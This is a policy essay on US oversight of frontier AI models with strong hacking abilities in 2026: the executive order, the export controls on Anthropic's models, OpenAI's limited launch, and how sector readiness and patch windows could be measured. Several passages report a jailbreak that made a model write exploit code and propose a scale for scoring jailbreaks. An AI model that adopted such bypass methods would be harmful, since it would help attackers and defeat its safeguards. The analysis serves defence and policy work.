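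Trump called off the signing a few hours before the event. Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) quotes him as saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and that it "could have been a blocker". Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that David Sacks, the administration's "AI czar", had taken the industry's concerns to Trump the night before. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary framework might one day become mandatory.

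The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also helped talk Trump out of signing. Musk and Meta denied it. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Musk said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign, and Meta gave a similar account of Zuckerberg's call. Trump ally Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservative leaders had urged Trump to sign the order and wanted more government oversight of "potentially dangerous" models.

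### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed an order on 2 June, this time without a ceremony (Fortune, 2026). LaCasse, writing for the privacy association IAPP, found one significant change from the draft: the government's access to a model would last up to 30 days instead of 90. The signed text is in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

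The order gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The NSA director sets the threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the head of CISA and others. A developer can ask whether a model still in development would qualify. But agencies share their assessments only "as appropriate", so the developer may never learn how its model scored.

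This benchmark sorts models and isn't a test they can fail. If a model crosses the threshold, its developer can use a voluntary framework, which the same agencies had to design by 1 August. The order doesn't forbid the model's release or require better safeguards.

Under the framework, the developer can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. Suppose that Heron's developer gives the government access on 1 March and allows the full 30 days. Trusted partners then get Heron on 31 March. The order sets no timetable after that. The developer could release Heron to the public on 1 April, which would leave a patch window of one day, or it could keep the model with its partners until late December.

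The order's 30-day period is a maximum, is optional, and ends before most defenders have seen the model, so the order does not create a fixed patch window. Some press accounts gave the impression that it did. The German broadcaster DW described the process as sharing models with the government 30 days before their public release, which would be closer to a waiting period if it were compulsory.

For the same reason, the cut from 90 days to 30 may have been good for defenders. While only the government has access to a model, companies that write hospital software can't use it to look for flaws in their own products. Under the May draft, Heron's partners might have waited until 30 May for access. The shorter review gives the government's evaluators less time, but if the date of public release stays the same, it leaves more time for repairs.

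The order also provides for the developer and the government to select the trusted partners together, which gives officials a say in who can start repairs early and an opportunity to favour friends. It gives less guidance about what the government may do with its own early access. The NSA, which attacks networks as well as defending them, would be among the first users of a model that finds zero-days. The order calls for suitable limits on the government's "use" of a model but leaves their content to the framework. Those limits would determine whether officials must report the flaws they find to the software's makers or may keep some for intelligence work.

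Part of the order concerns the outside world's readiness. The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. It would confirm that reported flaws are real, decide which patches are most urgent, and coordinate scanning for flaws so that teams don't search the same code. CISA's guidance was meant to help operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

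These are the organisations that a readiness condition would examine, and the clearinghouse would be a natural place to track their repairs. But the order does not tie this work to a release date. Heron's developer could release the model the day after the clearinghouse reported that most utilities had not installed an urgent patch. Funding was also uncertain. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget.

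Finally, the order rules out compulsory licensing by stating that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The May draft, which Trump objected to, already contained the same sentence.

The order's promise covers only what that one section authorises, and a later section preserves the authority that other laws give each department. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The Commerce Secretary could therefore use a different legal power to restrict a model without contradicting the order, and did so ten days later.

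### The export controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. The two share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards so that defenders can use its hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

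At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Such letters notify a named company that it needs an export licence for a named item. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce sends them fairly regularly, for example to companies exporting chip-making equipment to China, and keeps them private. This one was unprecedented in breadth because it required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model.

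The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those on Anthropic's own staff, because American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the country as an export. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobeying it, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that day, three days after Fable 5 went on sale.

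The letter gave no specific reason. Anthropic's later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), traces the decision to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration said it acted because Amazon had raised the problem and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously.

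Anthropic thought the finding was minor. It gave the same exploit task to eight other models, including GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all eight could do it. The company had an interest in this result, but the claim is specific enough for Amazon or the government to check. Neither side has published the full Amazon report. Officials may also have been less worried about that one piece of code than about what else the same trick might make possible, which a comparison on a single task can't show.

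The disagreement is partly about what to compare a model with. Anthropic compared Fable with models already on sale and found no added danger. That defence would have failed under Romney's 2024 bill, which compared a model with a person who has no frontier model. In June 2026 no public rule specified which comparison to use. Anthropic complained that holding every developer to the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments", because every developer's safeguards have some narrow weakness.

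Anthropic has since proposed a way to score jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A jailbreak would score higher if it let users do far more than existing tools can, if it worked for many kinds of attack, if it took little effort to turn into a real attack, and if it was easy to find. Anthropic's evidence suggests the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion. A universal jailbreak that unlocked most of the model's hacking skill with one prompt would be far worse. A shared scale would at least give companies and officials a common measure to argue over, though companies are poorly placed to decide alone what score justifies a recall.

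The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks beforehand. An annex named the partner organisations, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time". Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use the model. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed off the market.

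Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. The company had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. It also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. Fortune (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that officials had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, which could mean many things.

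In effect, Commerce had improvised a model test and applied it after release. Anthropic passed by improving its safeguards, but nobody had told it beforehand what the test required. The government had just forced the version with the old safeguards off the market. According to Anthropic, however, researchers at CAISI, another part of the government, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

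The controls also took Mythos 5 away from defenders. Glasswing partners lost access for two weeks, and Axios reports that the loss hurt the cyber capabilities of American allies. The partners could probably continue much of their work with Anthropic's older models, which remained available. But a rule meant to give defenders a head start would have let them keep Mythos 5 while withholding it from the public. Even after Commerce lifted the controls, Anthropic was coordinating with the government about which other Glasswing partners could regain access.

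### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

On 24 June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government had asked the company to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

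OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June, the day of Lutnick's partial exemption for Mythos 5, it gave GPT-5.6 to around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the limit applied to all three versions: Sol, the most powerful, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. According to Cyprus Mail (2026), OpenAI had said that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of cyber skill. The case for also holding back Luna, which was built for speed and low cost, is less clear from the outside.

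OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and others. According to the security publication teiss, Altman said that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The Commerce Department cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release on 8 July (Stan 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*), and OpenAI released it publicly the next day. The partners had received the model on 26 June, which gave them 13 days to patch before the public release.

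The partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days, a phase for which Executive Order 14409 sets no length. The 14 days that companies had reportedly asked for in May were a limit on a different phase, the time that the government would have a model before the partners did. There is no sign that officials chose 8 July because the partners had finished their repairs. Stan's account links the clearance to weeks of government testing, so it looks like another informal model test that also gave the partners a short time to patch.

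The executive order's framework did not yet exist when OpenAI released the model, and its deadline was still more than three weeks away. OpenAI had gone through a trial run of the unfinished procedure, and said that it was working with officials on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

### The unpublished August framework

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework on time. According to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Fortune (2026) reports that officials went through the finished framework with companies the next day, and that those at the meeting agreed to it.

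The government did not publish the framework. The executive order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and many people outside the process had expected to see the details. A White House official told Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner described its gaps in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an article for the legal publication Lawfare.

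Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people whom officials briefed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. During a 30-day government review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Various officials would take part, and no single office would run the review. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

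The preference for nearly finished models makes sense for testing, because a developer may add safeguards late and an evaluation of an early version could soon be out of date. It is less helpful for patching, because if the government first sees a model a month before partners do, and the developer is eager to sell a finished product, there will be pressure to keep the partners' phase short.

Leaving out open models is a bigger gap. The June order defined covered frontier models by their cyber capability and did not distinguish between hosted services and downloadable weights. The framework reportedly excludes open models, and nothing in it restricts them after release. Early review matters more for the security of open-weight models, since nobody can recall them. Without the framework's text, it is hard to know why they were excluded. The reason may be that a voluntary programme has little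 to offer their developers, or that the administration wants more American open models.

Secrecy could also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer for a review they know little about. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and right asked in September for the framework to be published, and notes that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. There is a reasonable case for hiding the benchmark itself, since a published test would show attackers which skills the NSA considers most dangerous and let developers train models to score just below the threshold. But attackers seem much less likely to benefit from knowing how long a review takes or how a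 developer can object to one.

The secrecy makes it difficult to tell what effect the framework has had since August. Outsiders don't know the threshold or who the trusted partners are, and Conner was still asking in October which models the framework covered. A developer could have given officials 30 days with a new model this autumn without customers or rivals knowing. GPT-5.6, which came out before the framework, therefore remains the clearest public example of a model released on a date the government approved.

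### Is this a licensing system?

Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, makes the fullest case that the government's actions together amount to licensing. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But Commerce showed in June that it could take a company's best model off the market overnight, and two weeks later OpenAI "voluntarily" limited GPT-5.6, then waited for official approval. In Conner's view, every developer now knows what might happen if it refuses a request, so the August framework is voluntary in name only.

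The administration denies that it is licensing models. On the day Trump signed the order, the White House wrote that the order created a process for companies to share cyber-capable models "voluntarily", and added, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The administration says the June controls addressed a single security problem that one company did not take seriously. It removed the controls once Lutnick had found the safeguards adequate. OpenAI's description of its own case gives the administration some support. The company called its limited launch a response to a request, which Fortune (2026) contrasts with Anthropic's case.

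Independent readings of the order's text also support the administration. The Congressional Research Service concluded in July that the order stops short of formal licensing. It was more worried that a voluntary scheme would miss problems, because a major developer might decline to take part or a review might be too short. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order Reveals Accelerationists Still Rule the Roost*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, indicates in its title that the order would do little to constrain the industry.

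These readings don't really refute Conner, who is describing what officials did more than what Trump signed. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to release Fable 5 on 9 June, but by the evening of 12 June it needed a licence to let a Canadian use it. GPT-5.6 had no licence requirement, yet OpenAI held it back until the Commerce Department approved. The best evidence that OpenAI did not feel free to refuse is its own explanation that it accepted the limited preview because this was "the strongest path to broader availability". OpenAI would not have needed a path if it had believed it could release the model to everyone that day without consequences.

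Conner's case is weaker in two places. There is no public evidence that officials threatened OpenAI, and the company had other reasons to cooperate, including wanting to influence the framework it would later have to follow. Conner also writes that Trump is "determining the standards those models must meet", but no account of the reported framework describes a standard that a model has to meet or a power to refuse release. The framework gives officials access to models and a period for review. The government's actions in June and July look like licensing for two companies. Whether the framework continues that licensing depends on what happens if a developer releases a covered frontier model against the government's advice, which no developer has publicly done yet.

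In some ways the arrangement is worse for a developer than licensing under published rules. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. Both are asking for a more formal power than the administration claims to be using.

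## How could an official certify that a sector is ready?

Under a readiness condition, an official would have to sign a finding that, for example, American hospitals can withstand the misuse of a particular model. Since no bill or order requires such a finding, there is no agreed checklist. A sensible one would include whether hospitals have repaired the flaws they know about, how quickly they repair new ones, whether they can contain an attack and recover from it, and how much they depend on the same suppliers. An official can observe some of this fairly well, but nobody can count the undiscovered flaws, which matter most.

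### What an official can see

Known flaws are the easiest to check. An official who has a list of the software a hospital runs can compare it with published patches. This is mostly clerical work, and a scanner can do much of it from outside for machines that face the internet. CISA already scans federal agencies this way, and agencies must keep that access open and confirm every quarter which internet addresses and domain names are theirs (CISA, 2026). But such a scan won't detect an infusion pump on a hospital's internal network, and the hospital may not have a complete list of its own equipment. The official then has to trust the hospital's records or send an examiner.

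The United States has about 6,000 hospitals and 50,000 community water systems, too many to visit before each release, so examiners would have to sample. Suppose the rule requires nine in ten large water utilities to have installed the urgent patches, and examiners visit 100 utilities chosen at random. If 90 of them have the patches, the true share could still easily be 85 percent. An official who wanted to be nearly certain could require 96 out of 100, which a sector at exactly 90 percent would reach only about 2 percent of the time. But a sector where 95 percent of utilities had installed the patches would fail that check more than half the time. The official therefore has to accept some risk of either certifying a sector that isn't ready or holding back a model when the sector is ready.

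Counting known flaws would also favor hospitals that never look for them, because their lists would be empty. The official would need to look for flaws directly, or at least pay someone independent to do it.

An official can sometimes estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered, using the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 100 flaws in a hospital records program and a second team, working separately, finds 80, of which 40 are also on the first team's list. The second team found 40 percent of the first team's flaws, which suggests that its 80 flaws are about 40 percent of the total, or 200 flaws in all. The teams have found 140 different flaws between them, so about 60 remain hidden. This estimate assumes that the teams search independently. Two teams using the same model will tend to find the same easy flaws, so their lists will overlap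 too much and the estimate of what remains will be too low. The estimate also leaves out flaws that only next year's model could find.

### How quickly organisations repair flaws

The US government set a standard for its own agencies on 10 June 2026, eight days after Trump signed the executive order. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), a binding operational directive that federal civilian agencies must follow, ranks flaws by whether the machine is exposed to the public internet, whether CISA's catalogue lists the flaw as already used by attackers, whether an attacker could automate every step, and whether the attacker would get total or only partial control of the machine.

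When a flaw meets all four criteria, the agency has three days to deal with it and must also check whether someone has already broken in, CyberScoop reports. The agency can fix, disable or remove the software. *US cuts cyber patch window to three days as AI threats rise* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes CISA official Chris Butera as saying that defenders can't take weeks to deal with systems that attackers can exploit "en masse" without human help.

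The three-day deadline applies to few flaws. At one large agency that CISA studied, only 1 percent of flaws fell into that tier and 60 percent could wait for the next system upgrade, according to Paubox, a company that sells email security to healthcare providers. Rosanes describes deadlines of up to two weeks for many flaws and up to two months for the least serious. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, similarly recommends that private security teams rank flaws by evidence of exploitation, exposure and business impact as well as severity scores. A readiness finding would also have to set priorities, because no sector would ever pass if every flaw had to be repaired.

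The directive doesn't bind hospitals, banks or water utilities. It also excludes national security systems and some systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. It doesn't apply directly to contractors either, although agencies must review their contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals, reports that CISA "strongly encouraged" state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure to follow it. Cyber insurers may have more influence than CISA's encouragement, since Rosanes expects them to use the three-day standard when judging applicants.

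Even the agencies bound by the directive had 180 days to meet the new deadlines, according to ExecutiveGov. That period ends around 7 December, so it is too early to know whether a government department can meet a three-day deadline, let alone a rural hospital. The directive is also an awkward template for a release rule, because one of its four criteria is that attackers have already used the flaw, while a readiness finding concerns attacks that haven't started.

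Outside government, repair is much slower. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Moody's report in which the median time to patch is 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days for other flaws. Paubox gives a median of 43 days for known exploited flaws, and says that organisations fully repaired only 26 percent of them in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. Both medians could be right for their own samples, but an official who had to certify that hospitals patch "within 60 days" would reach a different decision depending on which one they used. Attackers are faster than either median. The security firm Rapid7 found that 71 percent of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

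Some statistics make repair look worse than it is. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports data on 1,293 firms in which 86 to 97 percent of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old. Even a firm that fixes nine flaws in ten within a week, but never fixes the tenth, would find that almost all its open flaws were old. To certify speed, an official should track a set of flaws from the day their patches came out and count how many remain open after a fixed time.

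The number of flaws to repair is rising too. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026), from a German site that covers AI, reports that the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 publicly recorded flaws for 2026 by 13 November. Another tally had 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) cites Google figures showing that the monthly total rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August.

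More recorded flaws may not mean more danger, since the flaws existed before anyone recorded them and many now have patches. VulnCheck says attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, a share that has stayed stable. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The two companies must be counting exploitation differently, because 1.4 percent of 100,000 recorded flaws is 1,400. If a rule told an official to check "exploited flaws" without saying whose list to use, the workload could differ tenfold depending on the list.

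### What Anthropic's ledger shows

Project Glasswing has produced the best public record of what happens after a model finds a flaw. Anthropic keeps a ledger of flaws that its models found in open-source software. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity reviewed the 2 November version and found 217 flaws marked fixed. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that maintainers had been told of another 4,866 that were not marked fixed. By this count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws they had been told about.

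The dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes alongside the ledger gives a better figure, with 629 of 5,087 reported flaws patched, or about 12 percent. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report, and that the ledger lists only 217 of them as "fixed."

The trend in fixes depends heavily on which count is used. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) emphasizes that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and early November. But the dashboard figure rose by 208 over about the same two months, from the 421 reported for September in Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Garrity's conclusion that fixes have stalled therefore looks wrong. VulnCheck sells data about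 flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is disinterested.

Even 12 percent is low, but that doesn't necessarily mean maintainers neglected the reports. The ledger grew by 4,613 entries in those two months, so many of the reports had probably reached maintainers only a few weeks earlier. Some reports also describe nothing dangerous. The maintainer of curl, a program that moves data across the internet, assessed 25 of 34 reports and found that 19 weren't security flaws and the other six were minor. Among the findings that both Claude and maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent critical or high in severity, compared with 51.3 percent for maintainers.

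The ledger also leaves out most of Glasswing, including what partners such as Microsoft fix in their own products, where repair seems to be going faster. Anthropic says one Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times the usual number of patches. Across the whole project, participants had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

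The ledger's bigger limitation for a readiness finding is that it tracks software projects, not the organisations that use them. Anthropic notes that a released patch may not be widely installed. To assess hospitals, an official would have to find out which of the 680 affected projects are used in hospital software, then check whether each hospital has installed the patched versions. The federal vulnerability clearinghouse could help match projects to hospital software, but somebody would still have to collect the hospitals' software inventories.

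The ledger does clearly show a backlog in human review, which Anthropic calls "the rate limiting step". Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. A rule requiring maintainers to repair nine in ten reported flaws would therefore depend on how many flaws the developer chose to report. A developer could release its model sooner by reporting fewer, which would defeat the purpose of a patch window.

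### Containing an attack and recovering from it

Some flaws will always remain, so it may be more useful to examine what happens after an attacker gets in. A hospital that separates its networks might lose its billing system but keep its intensive care unit running. If it has clean backups and has practised restoring them, it might recover in two days instead of three weeks. An official can test which systems keep running and how long recovery takes, even for attacks that use a previously unknown flaw.

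Financial authorities moved in this direction during 2026. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial regulators. In August he wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors. According to the FSB's press release (2026), he asked governments to make it a priority that developers release and deploy their models safely. He asked financial firms to make sure that they and their critical technology suppliers could respond to attacks and recover. Bailey warned that frontier AI could change how quickly, widely and cheaply attackers strike, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* reports. He was also worried that financial firms' reliance on a few outside technology providers could turn one failure into a loss of confidence across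 the market, according to Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20*.

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector* (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), a June note from the International Monetary Fund, recommends seven actions to national authorities. It gives its authors' views, not the Fund's official position. The most relevant recommendation here is to expand exercises that test whether firms can contain an attack, keep operating and recover when many institutions and a shared supplier fail together. The note also recommends that these exercises include the financial effects, such as a bank running short of cash because a payment system has been down for days.

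Bailey's letter and the IMF note both discuss bank resilience and model release or its governance. Judging by the FSB's summaries and the note itself, neither makes release conditional on that resilience. They are better read as support for measuring readiness than for requiring it before release.

Certification would be easiest in banking, because supervisors already run tests of this kind. Under the Bank of England's CBEST scheme, hired testers copy the methods of real attackers and try to break into a bank's live systems. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires similar tests of larger or more important financial firms, normally at least every three years. In 2024 the European Central Bank asked 109 banks how they would recover from an attack that had got past every defence and damaged their core systems' databases, and had 28 of them carry out an actual recovery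 test. In May 2026 the British authorities asked the firms they regulate to strengthen their recovery capabilities and oversight of suppliers because of frontier models, according to Digital Watch's *UK authorities issue guidance on frontier AI cyber risks in finance*.

A readiness condition could adapt these tests by giving the testers the new model. If Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, can't help a skilled team shut down any of 20 randomly chosen hospitals within a week, that is much better evidence that the sector is ready than a count of patches. The tests would be slow and expensive, and some hospitals would reasonably worry about a test going wrong while patients are in the building. The tests would also miss attacks that a cleverer team would have tried.

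Shared suppliers are harder to assess. If most hospitals in a state use the same company to store patient records, each hospital could pass its own test even though a failure at that company would close them all. Adrian and colleagues write that oversight of these dependencies is at an early stage, with "limited standardized metrics" and uneven coverage between countries. An official can ask each hospital for its suppliers, but it is much harder to learn who supplies those companies. The IMF note warns that neither firms nor authorities may know where the most important concentrations are.

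### Six sectors and one date

Suppose a law holds Heron back until officials have certified six sectors: hospitals, banks, electricity, water, telecoms and transport. Each has an 80 percent chance of being ready by 1 September, and the chances are independent. The chance that all six are ready by then is 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. For Heron to have an 80 percent chance of being released on time, each sector would need about a 96 percent chance of being ready.

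The sectors aren't independent. If they all rely on the same cloud company and their readiness depends entirely on its repairs, they will be ready or unready together, and the chance that all of them are ready rises to 80 percent. That could allow an earlier release, but an attacker who got into the cloud company could harm every sector at once.

A law could require fewer than all six sectors to be ready. The chance that at least five are ready is about 66 percent, and the chance that at least four are ready is about 90 percent. But attackers can choose their targets, so if hospitals are the sector that isn't ready, certifying the other five won't help patients. A threshold within each sector, such as nine in ten hospitals, is easier to justify because the few hospitals that aren't ready can get individual help while the rest of the sector is protected.

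If officials check again on 1 December, the probability that all six sectors are ready rises to about 78 percent. By a third check it is about 95 percent. These figures assume that ready sectors stay ready and that each unready sector has an 80 percent chance of being ready at the next check. But a water sector that failed because it has no money will probably fail again in December, and sectors that passed may not stay ready, because new flaws will keep appearing in them.

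Under a partial release, Heron's developer could offer the model for ordinary coding in May, keep the strongest hacking functions for verified defenders, and relax the safeguards as each sector qualified. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, although it didn't base its decisions on any sector's readiness. Partial release works only if the safeguards hold, so it can't work for models with downloadable weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

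A law could also set a final date after which the developer may release the model even if some sectors aren't ready. The readiness condition then becomes a waiting period that can end early. I think a limit like this is hard to avoid, because otherwise one sector could block the release forever.

The final date also limits an incentive problem. A sector has to pay for its own repairs, but the developer bears the cost of a delay, so a sector can keep a dangerous model off the market for free by doing nothing. A well-meaning hospital board with a small budget might think it more responsible to let the law keep Heron away for another year than to replace old equipment. A sector might also put off repairs in the hope that the developer will pay for them. That could be fair, since the developer profits from the release, but it would reward the sectors that had prepared least.

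A final date takes away the hospital's excuse for being unprepared, but doesn't by itself give it a reason to prepare. To create that reason, the law would also need to require the sector to prepare, fund organizations that can't afford to, and penalize those that can but don't. Two earlier episodes show how regulators have done this.

### Bank examiners before the year 2000

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might have read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculated interest or rejected payments. The date was fixed, so the banks had to be ready by then.

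US bank regulators, working through the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council, divided preparation for the Year 2000 computer problem into five phases, each with deadlines: awareness, assessment, renovation, validation and implementation. Banks had to largely finish testing their own critical systems by the end of 1998 and complete all critical testing by 30 June 1999, which left six months to fix any remaining problems. Examiners visited the banks and rated their progress as satisfactory, needing improvement or unsatisfactory. Regulators could take formal action against a bank that fell behind, and in November 1997 they issued orders against a Georgia banking group.

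Many small banks relied on outside companies to process their accounts, so the regulators' examiners inspected those companies too. In March 1998 Congress passed a law that gave the regulators of savings institutions and credit unions the same power over suppliers that other bank regulators had. An official certifying hospitals today would want a similar power over the companies that store patient records.

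By the second half of 1999, examiners had rated about 99 percent of institutions satisfactory, and only minor problems occurred at the new year. This is encouraging evidence that officials can check thousands of organisations against a common standard, but weaker evidence that the ratings were accurate, because some countries that prepared much less also had few serious failures.

The banks' task was also easier than preparing for Heron. They knew what kind of flaw to look for and when it would cause trouble, and they could test a repaired system by setting its clock forward. A hospital has no equivalent test for the zero-days that next year's model will find. A bank that ignored the problem also mostly endangered its own business, whereas a sector that ignores its flaws under a readiness condition delays the AI developer's release.

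### 5G service near airports

In the second case, AT&T and Verizon delayed the launch of new 5G mobile service. They had planned to switch it on on 5 December 2021, using frequencies near those of aircraft radio altimeters. These instruments measure a plane's height above the ground, and pilots depend on them when landing in poor visibility. The Federal Communications Commission had approved the service, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) feared it would interfere with the altimeters.

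The companies agreed to wait until 5 January 2022, and then until 19 January. When they switched on the service, they kept some transmitters near airports off or at lower power. Meanwhile, the FAA assessed altimeters model by model and cleared aircraft carrying them to land in low visibility at particular airports. By 20 January it had cleared about 78 percent of the US commercial fleet.

The remaining aircraft needed new filters or altimeters. In June 2022 the companies agreed to keep some limits near airports for another year while airlines installed them, and the government kept the new deadline of 1 July 2023. About a week before the deadline, roughly a fifth of the domestic fleet still wasn't ready. From July, the FAA barred unmodified airliners from low-visibility landings at the affected airports. Delta, which still had about 190 such planes, said it would route them around bad weather.

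Most customers waited about six weeks, and full service near airports came nearly 19 months late. Partial release kept the wait short for most customers, because the companies could serve the rest of the country while the airlines refitted their planes. Until July 2023, an airline that put off its refit mainly caused problems for the phone companies. The final date shifted those problems to the airline.

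A release rule for AI models could shift the burden in the same way, for example by releasing Heron on a fixed date and then restricting what an unprepared utility may connect to the internet. The rest would be harder to copy. The FAA knew which altimeters were in use and could test them against a known signal, and the phone companies could reduce power near a runway. A hosted model can't be limited by location in that way, because someone using it in one country can attack a hospital in another. The FAA could also ground a plane in fog without stranding anyone for long, but no regulator can order a hospital or a water utility to stop operating until it has installed its patches.

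## How long would a patch window need to be?

A law has to name a number of days if it imposes a waiting period or puts a final date on a readiness condition. The 90 days in the White House's May draft and the 30 in the signed order came more from bargaining than calculation. *A Buffer Is Not a Cure* (2026), by Rob T. Lee, describes 30 as a compromise between security people who wanted more and developers who wanted far less. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, had no better number when a reporter asked for one.

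Two papers from July 2026 try to calculate the best length. One finds that the best window is 12 or 24 weeks, depending on whether defenders have one flaw to repair or two. The other suggests that a window of any length will often fail if attackers can soon get a similar model elsewhere. Both build on an older result about how long to keep a single flaw secret.

### The best deadline for one flaw

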